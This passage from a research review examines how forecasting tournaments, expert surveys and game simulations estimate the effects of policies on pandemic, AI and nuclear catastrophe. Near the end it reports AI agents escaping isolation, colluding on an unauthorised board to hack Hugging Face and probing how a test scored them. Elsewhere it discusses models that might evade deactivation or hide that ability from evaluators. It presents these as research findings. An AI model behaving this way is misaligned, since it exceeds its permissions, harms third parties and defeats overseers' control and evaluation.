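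The ranking of policies is reliable only if policies change the risk by a fixed proportion, and the same would be true for existential risk. A vaccine prize can save many more lives if the pandemic lasts longer than expected, while a three-week order has most of its effect early. So forecasters who misjudge how a pandemic will develop can also misjudge which policy is better.

Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research on what governments had done. Sharma and colleagues studied 114 areas of Europe and found that bans on gatherings of more than 30 people were among the least effective measures, which fits the low rank of the ban on gatherings of more than 50. Two other studies found weak evidence for contact tracing, which forecasters also ranked low. The clearest mismatch is the stay-at-home order. Forecasters ranked it first among single policies, but several later studies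 found only weak evidence for it. Karger and colleagues point out that the tournament's order was stricter than most American ones.

These comparisons support the ranking only loosely. The later studies examined different versions of the policies and measured infections as often as deaths. Most also relied on governments' own choices, so they faced the endogeneity problem that the tournament's questions were worded to avoid. That problem could make stay-at-home orders look useless even if they worked.

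### Why agreement between teams is not accuracy

Karger and colleagues' main evidence for the tournament is that two teams with no contact produced similar rankings. The rank correlation was 0.83 for savings in 2020, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. With 13 policies, this means that a typical policy was about two places apart on the two lists. The teams agreed less about the good and bad ends of the range, with correlations of 0.60 at the 25th percentile of deaths and 0.74 at the 75th.

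Part of this agreement follows from logic alone. Any careful forecaster will expect a bundle of policies to save at least as many lives as each of its parts, and a ban on gatherings of more than ten people to save at least as many as a ban on gatherings of more than 50. Two teams could therefore agree on these rankings without knowing anything about how the virus spreads.

Shared evidence explains more of the teams' agreement. Both teams read published epidemiological models, medical papers and the news, and their members had similar forecasting records, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. The rank correlation of 0.83 also ignores the size of the effects, so it would be the same if one team doubled all its estimates.

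Reciprocal scoring gave people another reason to converge. In Karger and colleagues' survey, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed it (37%) admitted to sometimes misreporting their beliefs, and they estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Seven people gave as a reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. Five thought they could identify patterns in how forecasters would answer, four expected the other group to be biased, and three thought they had information that the other group lacked.

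The experiment also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from reciprocal scoring. Two teams paid a flat fee might have agreed just as well. A version for existential risk should include such teams. It should also include some policies whose effects a trial is about to measure, so that the organisers can check whether agreement goes along with accuracy.

An experiment should also choose teams that start from different assumptions. Karger and colleagues describe a related plan by Scoblic and colleagues, who divided thinking about China into four schools and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict each school's forecasts. For AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues have already recruited two such schools, the sceptics and the worried participants. If both groups gave a policy the same relative risk despite the gap between their baselines,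 that would be better evidence than agreement between two teams of superforecasters, because the groups are less likely to share mistakes.

### Forecasting the results of randomised trials

A randomised trial measures a policy's causal effect, and forecasters don't have to imagine that all else is equal because the trial's organisers arrange it. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast an experiment in which online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes under 15 different forms of pay or encouragement. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. The experts' forecasts were more accurate than those of non-experts, but the experts were no better at ranking the 15 treatments, which is what a funder choosing between policies needs.

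Forecasters did much worse in *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021). Researchers tested 54 four-week programmes, designed by 30 scientists, to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Nearly half of the programmes worked, raising weekly visits by between 9% and 27%. Impartial judges failed to predict which would work best. Forecasters may have done better in the key-pressing study because some of its treatments simply paid people more, and it is easy to guess that more pay produces more effort. The gym programmes were mostly variations on similar kinds of encouragement, just as many proposals for AI regulation are variations on similar rules.

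AI models can now make such forecasts too. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the answers of Americans in 70 survey experiments that together tested 476 effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data, so memorised results do not explain the accuracy. However, predictions can correlate highly with the actual effects even if they are all too large or all too small.

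Trials such as these measure outcomes that are common and quick to appear, and they randomise individuals rather than governments. A randomised laboratory trial of AI assistance, whose result forecasters also tried to predict, is closer to the subject of catastrophe. For evidence that bears directly on existential risk, researchers would need to ask forecasters to predict the relative risk in trials where the outcome is a rare accident, such as an infection caught in a laboratory, and score how accurate they were. The results could at least help correct other forecasts. If forecasters regularly predict effects twice as large as trials find, a funder has some reason to discount the effect they predict for a treaty.

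### Replaying history in a computer game

A trial can't show what would have happened if a country had chosen a different leader. Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* gives the example of the Soviet Union's collapse. Conservatives say that Ronald Reagan won the Cold War, and liberals say that the Soviet economy was failing anyway. Both claims depend on what would have happened without President Reagan, which nobody can observe. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock compares such arguments to a clinical trial in which the researchers invent the data for the control group.

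IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, set out to test this kind of reasoning. Its programme description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, notes that intelligence agencies draw lessons from past failures by judging what would have happened if analysts had worked differently, and that very little research had measured the accuracy of such judgements. Several teams competed to improve these judgements. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* reports that one team received $4.5 million to work with the University of Maryland and others on helping analysts reason through several possible paths.

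Since nobody can rerun real history, the organisers used simulations. Tetlock, who took part, described the one built on Civilization V, a strategy game about rival civilisations. AI players played the game, and forecasters read a "world report" on how it had unfolded, then said what would have happened if something had been different at, say, turn 100. The organisers could go back to that turn, make the change and rerun the game to check the answers. Forecasters could not use machine learning, which might have replayed the game millions of times. They also could not run the counterfactual experiments themselves, so like real analysts they had only the record of what happened.

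In 2019, before the work was finished, Tetlock said that some people who knew the game well did not forecast accurately, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. He offered this as a tentative finding and gave no scores. The contrast is similar to the one between subject experts and superforecasters, and he expected the best forecasters to combine both kinds of skill. IARPA says that hundreds of people made predictions in the programme and that it improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary does not include the size of the improvement.

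Tetlock thought the really big question was whether such skill carries over to the real world. In his view, the game resembled real politics in that many causes interact, some choices are hard to reverse, and chance plays a part. Researchers could test this by having the same people forecast both simulated counterfactuals and real randomised trials, and seeing whether those who do well at one do well at the other. Other research programmes use a similar approach without forecasting as the goal. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, built four simulated societies with hidden causes and had teams of social scientists investigate them.

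### AI models as forecasters of simulated interventions

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the same idea to test AI models. Its worlds come from Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. A model reads a report of about 300 lines on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecasts later turns, up to turn 270. For a policy question, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, make one change and play the copy forward. They can then compare the model's conditional forecast with what happened in the copy. This lets them score forecasts of P(U|do(C)), the probability of U if someone makes C happen, which real-world tournaments can almost never do.

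Nine AI models released in 2025 forecast the effects of two interventions. One switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. For each intervention, every model's conditional forecasts were closer on average to what happened in the changed world than its ordinary forecasts were. Being told about the change therefore improved the models' forecasts.

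A conditional forecast can score better than an unconditional one even if the model estimated the policy's effect incorrectly. Suppose a model gives a city a 50% chance of surviving, or 60% under a republic, and the city survives in the copy of the game that was changed to a republic. The conditional forecast scores better even if the city would have survived anyway. The game also involves chance, so two copies can turn out differently without any intervention.

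A placebo test shows only that the content of the condition affects a model's forecasts. Lee and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The model responded strongly to the intervention, but its forecasts were badly wrong.

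To check a policy's effect, the organisers would have to play each version many times and compare how often the outcome occurs. Lee and colleagues propose such repeated runs as a next step. Simulation makes this practical even for small risks. If a policy cuts the chance of a civilisation's collapse from 2% to 1.5%, about 11,000 runs with the policy and 11,000 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The organisers could then check a forecaster's estimated relative risk of 0.75 against the results.

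Such tests would be most useful for rare bad outcomes, but early results suggest that the models forecast these poorly. Lee and colleagues cite a companion analysis in which a model estimated a level that each civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the most distant forecasts, about half the treasuries ended up below that level. The models also did worse on yes-or-no questions about more distant events. The nine models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is worse than always answering 50%.

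In a small pilot, ten members of the public, not experienced forecasters, made 240 forecasts about two simulated worlds. Their combined forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly across all the options. Lee and colleagues treat the pilot only as a check that people can do the task.

Some evidence links forecasting skill in the simulation to skill on real-world questions. Across 30 AI models, scores on the game's ordinary questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on real-world questions. The correlation was 0.63 for the nearest events and 0.17 for events 150 turns ahead, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Lee and colleagues have not yet made the same comparison for interventions. Their computer-controlled civilisations also follow fixed rules, unlike governments that change their behaviour when a new policy threatens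 them.

They suggest adding simulations of epidemics, which would produce many severe outbreaks and show how each intervention changes them. These simulations would be closer to existential risk than a strategy game is, and forecasters could practise predicting these effects, which the COVID-19 tournament could not check. But the designers would have to decide how a pathogen spreads and what a policy does to it. If the designers were wrong about how real outbreaks get out of control, forecasters would learn to predict the simulation's mistakes.

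## Tournaments, interviews and structured debate about AI risk

Forecasters can practise on a simulated epidemic because scientists broadly agree about how infections spread. But sceptics of AI risk and worried experts disagree about how advanced AI would behave, so neither side would trust a simulation built on the other's assumptions. Between 2022 and 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute studied this disagreement. It paid people on both sides to persuade each other, had a smaller group work out what divided them, and interviewed experts about which events would change their minds.

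### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, pay teams for accurate answers, and arrive at estimates that both groups could accept. The experts included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

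The organisers also rewarded persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, much as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed earlier that year. However, organisers can measure that improvement only on questions that resolve.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as the population falling below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI catastrophe, a broader category, the median expert gave 12% and the median superforecaster 2.13%. Experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI.

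Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported that participants' forecasts converged very little over four months of discussion. In the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence as ideal reasoners, but is less so if they look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

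The first finding need not reflect poor judgment, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to defend, and it matters for reciprocal scoring because a forecaster who misjudges what others believe will miss the median she is trying to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy on nearer questions does not settle who is right about 2100.

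### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers and participants thought the tournament had not given people a fair chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and doubted that they could absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other topics. One participant noticed that discussion in the teams dwindled, and another had seen nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

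Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, partly in response to these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views learn to describe each other's position fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It brought together the eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants whose forecasts supplied many of the earlier examples. The organisers asked them to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

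The sceptics began by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be unusually important, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with experts from the AI company DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for indicator questions. A moderator sat in on most of these calls.

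The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for indicators. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The organisers then chose four for forecasts that took about an hour. By the end, the estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had moved slightly.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
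|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved closer together, but the sceptics' mean forecast fell slightly. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

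The debate may not have caused even this change. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said this growing attention was the reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, and a fifth had moved some probability from extinction to a future in which AI takes control without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason. Without a comparison group of similar people who spent the eight weeks doing something else, we can't tell how much the arguments contributed.

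The journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its abstract, on the Wharton School's page for Philip Tetlock, covers two such studies and concludes that neither group changed its long-term estimates. Unchanged beliefs are not unusual after adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Clark and Tetlock, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed 13 of them. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies to test their competing theories, but no experiment could show which forecasters were right about 2100.

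Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the worried participants' lists of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own. Both lists included the arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics were just as good at listing the worried group's arguments, such as the speed of recent progress and the difficulty of alignment, meaning getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. The organisers did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and they accept that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it. Still, the participants spent 80 hours on the subject, so lack of exposure is not a plausible explanation.

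### How much a shared indicator could settle

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI models can replicate themselves and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant could expect the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, a reduction of about 5%.

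The question is useful because either answer would change one group's view. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't move the sceptics, but they would respond to a demonstration. The worried participants thought they might see one by 2030, so its absence would reassure them. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people discuss far more often, were weak indicators.

An effect of 5% is small, and adding more questions may not help much. The researchers did not ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, so nobody knows how much the leading indicators overlap. The participants may also have missed better questions, or events before 2030 may reveal too little about 2100.

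Another possible reason is that the two groups pictured different events from the same question. If a question says that an AI system has resisted being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine an odd laboratory result that technically meets the criteria. Each then gives a sensible conditional forecast, but for a different event. Question writers could reduce this problem by describing the damage as well as the behaviour, or by asking about the mild and severe versions separately.

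### What the two groups disagree about

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 there would be AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Asked when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans now have over other species, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

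The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy. The *Risk Analysis* abstract likewise reports that the gap shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond. However, the agreement may come partly from these questions covering more outcomes than existential catastrophe. Neither number deserves much weight. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of questions, though far less accurately than over two years, and there is no comparable evidence for a thousand years.

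The two groups still disagreed when the question included catastrophes that left survivors. Their median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%.

The remaining differences were about how the world works in general. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. These starting points are hard to test by 2030 because several more years of slow change would fit both.

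### Interviewing experts to find better indicators

The indicators in the collaboration came mostly from debate between the groups. In a project from 2022 to 2023, McCaslin and colleagues used private interviews instead. They spoke to 21 experts, whom they found through their funders and contacts and then through recommendations from the experts. They had hoped for a balance of views on how soon powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. But 13 of the experts gave more than a 10% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and only one gave less than 1%, so the researchers added three superforecasters who gave less than 10%.

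Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first explained the project and conditional trees, and promised $1,000 if a question from the interview became one of the most valuable in the study. The interviewee then gave a baseline probability of extinction, though one gave only a range of 0.1% to 50%.

Interviewees spent most of the hour building the tree. Each suggested events that might have happened by a first date and would make extinction look more likely, chose one, described it in more detail and estimated the probability of extinction if it occurred. They then did the same for two later dates, so the tree followed one path of increasingly alarming signs. The researchers began with fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070, but let interviewees choose their own after finding that these did not suit people who expected powerful AI soon. When an interviewee was already very pessimistic,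 the interviewer sometimes asked for reassuring signs instead.

After the interviews, a team of question writers wrote resolution criteria for the interviewees' questions, producing a set of 75. They considered several ways to define each event, looked for cases where a question might resolve incorrectly, and adjusted thresholds that would make the answer too predictable. One question asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have caused at least one of a list of harms. These include freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, and preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

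### Rating the questions

Rating 75 questions carefully would have taken each forecaster about 25 hours, so McCaslin and colleagues began with a quick filter. Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each question. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators, who knew the worried experts' views well, chose and ranked questions on the experts' behalf.

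The researchers kept eleven of the interview questions, including two they had picked at random from those both groups ranked in the bottom half. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question and later rated two more interview questions that had failed the filter. Eleven experts had less time and rated three or six questions each, so each question received four to six expert answers.

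For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The researchers chose these mainly by how many people had answered them, and excluded any directly about whether AI would cause extinction. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. The average interview question resolving by 2030 was nine times as informative as the average platform question (p = 0.025). For questions resolving later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

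Scores are percentages of the maximum value of information. For the superforecasters, the best interview question scored 6.34%. The best platform question, about whether researchers would succeed in aligning AI systems far more capable than people, scored 0.28%. The table gives the scores of several leading questions, with the only one from a platform last.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
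|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the response has not reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
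| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

About two-fifths of the interview questions concerned alignment or concrete harms from AI, compared with under a fifth of a larger set of platform questions. The platform questions were more often about how fast AI would advance.

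### How far to trust the comparison

The nine-fold advantage comes entirely from eight sceptics. The experts also rated two platform questions, and those scores are less favourable to the interviews. The question about human-level intelligence scored 4.19% among the experts, higher than the question about an AI that seeks power.

The question about AI keeping people from money and voting averaged 3.55% across eight people because one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%. This person thought the event had a 0.5% chance, but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of this person's total risk came from worlds in which the event occurs. The other seven thought the event far more likely and on average barely changed their estimates. Without that one person's answers, the question would score about 0.5%, and the average for all the interview questions resolving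 by 2030 would drop from about nine times the platform average to about six times. The interview questions would still score higher than the platform average, but their ranking relative to each other would not hold. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the interview questions. They used the mean because one outlier among eight people may represent a real minority in a larger population.

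The one-minute filter worked badly. The question that scored highest with the superforecasters was one of two rejected questions that the researchers later brought back. For the questions about 2030, the colleagues' rankings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own views. The experts ranked a question about AI making purchases autonomously second among those questions, though it was one of two that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half. The researchers never examined the other 62 interview questions further, and some of them may be better than the ones they did.

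The comparison was also uneven. People on Metaculus and Manifold choose questions because they are interesting or important in themselves, and nobody wrote them to be informative about extinction. The interviewers asked for questions that were, and offered money for them. The same eight superforecasters who helped choose the best of the 75 then scored them against the platform questions. A fairer test would apply the same filter to 75 platform questions about AI and compare the best from each set. The study does show that popularity is a poor guide to which questions are informative, at least for sceptics.

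Finally, all the superforecasters were sceptics and all the experts were worried, so no one can tell whether the groups preferred different questions because of their training, their forecasting skill or their opinion of the risk. Including worried superforecasters and sceptical AI researchers would help separate these explanations.

McCaslin and colleagues went further than the adversarial collaboration by asking about combinations of events. Seven of the superforecasters gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to the first four questions in the table, which cover a million deaths, an AI that tries to seize power, a feasible extinction-level pathogen and large-scale denial of basic rights. If all four events happened, the group's risk estimate would be 10.7 times as high, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its current level. Their average baseline in this survey was 0.94%,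 so the worst combination would raise it to about 10%, which is still below the 16.8% that the average expert in the study already gave.

The baseline was unstable. It had been 0.25% in July 2023, and by the second survey, in early 2024, two of the superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates. This may reflect events in between or the experience of thinking through 16 scenarios. The increase was larger than the effect of most individual questions, as implied by the group's average answers.

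### What the indicators imply for interventions

Neither study measured the effects of a policy, and changing an indicator would not necessarily change the risk. But people's indicators show which routes to catastrophe they take seriously, and an intervention can help only by blocking such a route. The worried experts' scores were highest for questions about alignment and political neglect of safety, so someone who shares their view has reason to fund alignment research and press for regulation while AI is still advancing. The sceptics' scores were highest for questions about visible harms and lethal technologies. This suggests different interventions, such as controls on dangerous biological materials, limits on AI systems that decide who can vote or use a bank account, and plans for responding to AI accidents. Many of these would be useful even if AI never develops goals of its own.

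A bad choice of indicator could divide the groups further. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimate of the risk by 1.5 and the superforecasters by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned AGI to mean that there was no AGI at all. A government that promised to tighten its rules if alignment failed would therefore be responding to an outcome that raises the experts' estimate and slightly lowers the superforecasters'. The question about pathogens may split them the other way, with multipliers of 1.9 for the superforecasters and 0.8 for the experts, although five experts are too few to be sure.

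Independent evaluation of AI models is the most promising common ground between sceptics and worried participants, because both groups would change their minds depending on the results. A law could set strict limits on developers that apply only if an evaluator finds that a model can replicate itself and evade deactivation. The median sceptic thought such a finding had a 1% chance by 2030, so would expect the law to have little effect on developers. The median worried participant put the chance at 25%, so would see the law as a serious safeguard. Both could support it without agreeing on the risk of extinction. The main objection, from the worried side, is that a model that can evade deactivation may also be able to hide that ability from the evaluator. Anyone who thinks this likely will want limits before the finding.

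The disagreement about dates also affects which interventions are worth pursuing. A programme that needs 40 years to build a new international institution is too slow if the danger will arrive around 2045. If the danger is more likely to come centuries from now, such a programme may be one of the best options available, and rules written for today's models will be obsolete long before they are needed.

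Some of the sceptics thought the difference in probabilities should not affect policy. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. This is a good argument for doing something about AI, but it doesn't help decide how much to spend. A funder who puts the risk at 0.12% may reasonably spend more on preventing pandemics or nuclear war than on AI, while one who puts it at 20% probably will not.

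### Indicators that events have overtaken

Recent events already bear on some of the questions. The question about an AI that seeks power lists hacking as an example, and is met only if developers try to disable a system that cost more than $5 million. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance by 2050 on average, and the experts 54%. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The incident may meet the question's criteria, depending on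 whether stopping a group of agents counts as trying to disable the AI. METR also thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, which is less alarming than trying to gain power.

The break-in makes the median sceptic's 1% estimate hard to defend. It does not settle the question that would bring the groups closest together, because hacking a company is not the same as replicating and evading deactivation.

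The second-highest-scoring question for 2030 among the superforecasters was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, would double every two years. They gave this a 33% chance and the experts gave it 17%. On average, the superforecasters said that such growth would multiply their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2.5. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, though one company's figures cannot settle a question about the whole industry.

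These forecasters recorded in advance how much each answer should change their forecasts, so the researchers can now check whether the forecasts changed that much. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a follow-up as questions resolve in 2030. Surveying the same eight superforecasters today would give an earlier result and cost far less than another round of interviews.

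## Surveys on how policies would change nuclear and biological risk

In the studies of AI risk, researchers mostly asked forecasters which events would change their minds. Researchers who study nuclear and biological weapons have asked directly how much particular policies would lower the chance of a disaster. In the nuclear case, they also asked how likely governments were to adopt each policy and how much a large grant would raise that likelihood. A funder can use those answers to estimate what the grant would achieve.

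### The 2024 nuclear survey

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters. The study's ultimate question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. To get a range of opinion, the researchers asked each person they approached to name two people who would largely agree with that person about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Participants took one survey on possible causes of a catastrophe and another on policies, and spent a median of nine hours on the two.

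The median expert gave a baseline of 5% and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In a shorter survey of 401 members of the public, the median was 10%. The experts' forecasts varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 18.5%.

In the survey on causes, participants said what they would believe if they knew that an event would happen by 2030, so their answers include whatever the event would reveal about the world. The median expert would triple their forecast after fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year, and gave such fighting a 5% chance. They would multiply their forecast by 2.3 after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the median expert thought 25% likely. Many other events, including a promise by the United States never to use nuclear weapons first, would not change the median participant's forecast. About half of the experts would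 raise their forecasts after an accidental nuclear explosion, but roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs, because the accident might frighten governments into taking precautions.

Williams and colleagues asked participants in the policy survey to count only a policy's causal effects. For an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, for example, participants were supposed to include the effect of limiting the number of weapons and ignore what the agreement might reveal about relations between the two countries.

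This instruction guards against selection bias only if people follow it, and one comparison suggests that the way a question presents an event may also affect the answers. In the survey on causes, the median participant said that a summit between adversaries would not change the risk. In the policy survey, the median of ten experts on the United States and China said that regular high-level dialogue between the two would cut the risk by 25%. Regular dialogue is a bigger commitment than a single summit, and participants may have assumed that at least one summit would happen anyway and included it in their baselines. People may also look harder for a benefit when a question calls something a policy.

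### What the six policies would do

All participants considered the same six general policies. One was a crisis communications network, a secure, encrypted system that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk to one another, in pairs or as a group. Another was a failsafe review, in which each nuclear-armed government would look for ways a false alarm, technical fault or human error could lead to a launch, and plan how to prevent it. The other four were limits on AI in nuclear command systems, ratification of the treaty that bans nuclear tests, a treaty to stop producing material for nuclear bombs, and an end to the American president's power to order a launch alone.

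The table shows the median participant's estimate of how much each policy would reduce the risk, as a share of the baseline and in percentage points.

| Policy | Experts, share of risk | Experts, points | Superforecasters, share of risk | Superforecasters, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 0.85 | 15% | 0.10 |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 0.50 | 7% | 0.04 |
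| Test ban treaty | 10% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.01 |
| End to president's sole authority | 10% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.02 |
| Treaty on bomb material | 9% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.01 |
| All six together | 50% | 2.00 | 42% | 0.30 |

Experts and superforecasters ranked the six policies in almost the same order, although superforecasters expected each to reduce risk by less. The median expert thought that all six together would halve the risk, less than the 65% reduction that the separate estimates would give if the effects combined multiplicatively.

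Participants who thought the network would help a lot often mentioned the Cuban Missile Crisis, when slow communication between leaders was dangerous. Sceptics replied that some states have not used their existing hotlines, that a hostile government could use the network to spread false information, and that the network would not address the reasons countries might fight. Sceptics of failsafe reviews said that accidents contribute little to the risk and that nuclear-armed states already conduct their own reviews. The survey on causes partly supports them. The median participant's forecast would not change after an accidental explosion, but it would triple after a launch by a government that wrongly believed it was under attack, which the reviews are also meant to prevent.

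Ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons was the most divisive policy. About 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought it would raise the risk, by slowing the American response in a crisis and weakening deterrence. The survey could rank only the policies on its list, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the list leaned towards restraint, whereas some experts believe that stronger arsenals prevent war.

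Multiplying a typical baseline by the proportional reductions in the shares column does not give the figures in the points column, because there may be no expert who held both typical values. For the test ban treaty, a 10% cut to a 5% baseline is 0.5 points, but the median reduction was 0.05 points. For the treaty on bomb material, the same calculation gives 0.45 points, but the published median was 0.01. About two-fifths of experts thought that each treaty would have no effect, and a quarter of all the experts had baselines of 1% or less, so even a large proportional cut to their baselines amounts to very few points.

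The shares also understate the effect of policies that are already likely. The ten experts who considered dialogue between the United States and China gave it a 45% chance of happening without extra funding. If their baselines included that chance, a 25% cut from the baseline is a cut of about 38% from the risk without dialogue. The communications network also had a 25% cut from the baseline, but only a 15% chance of adoption, so the same calculation gives a cut of about 28%.

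### What a $500 million grant would buy

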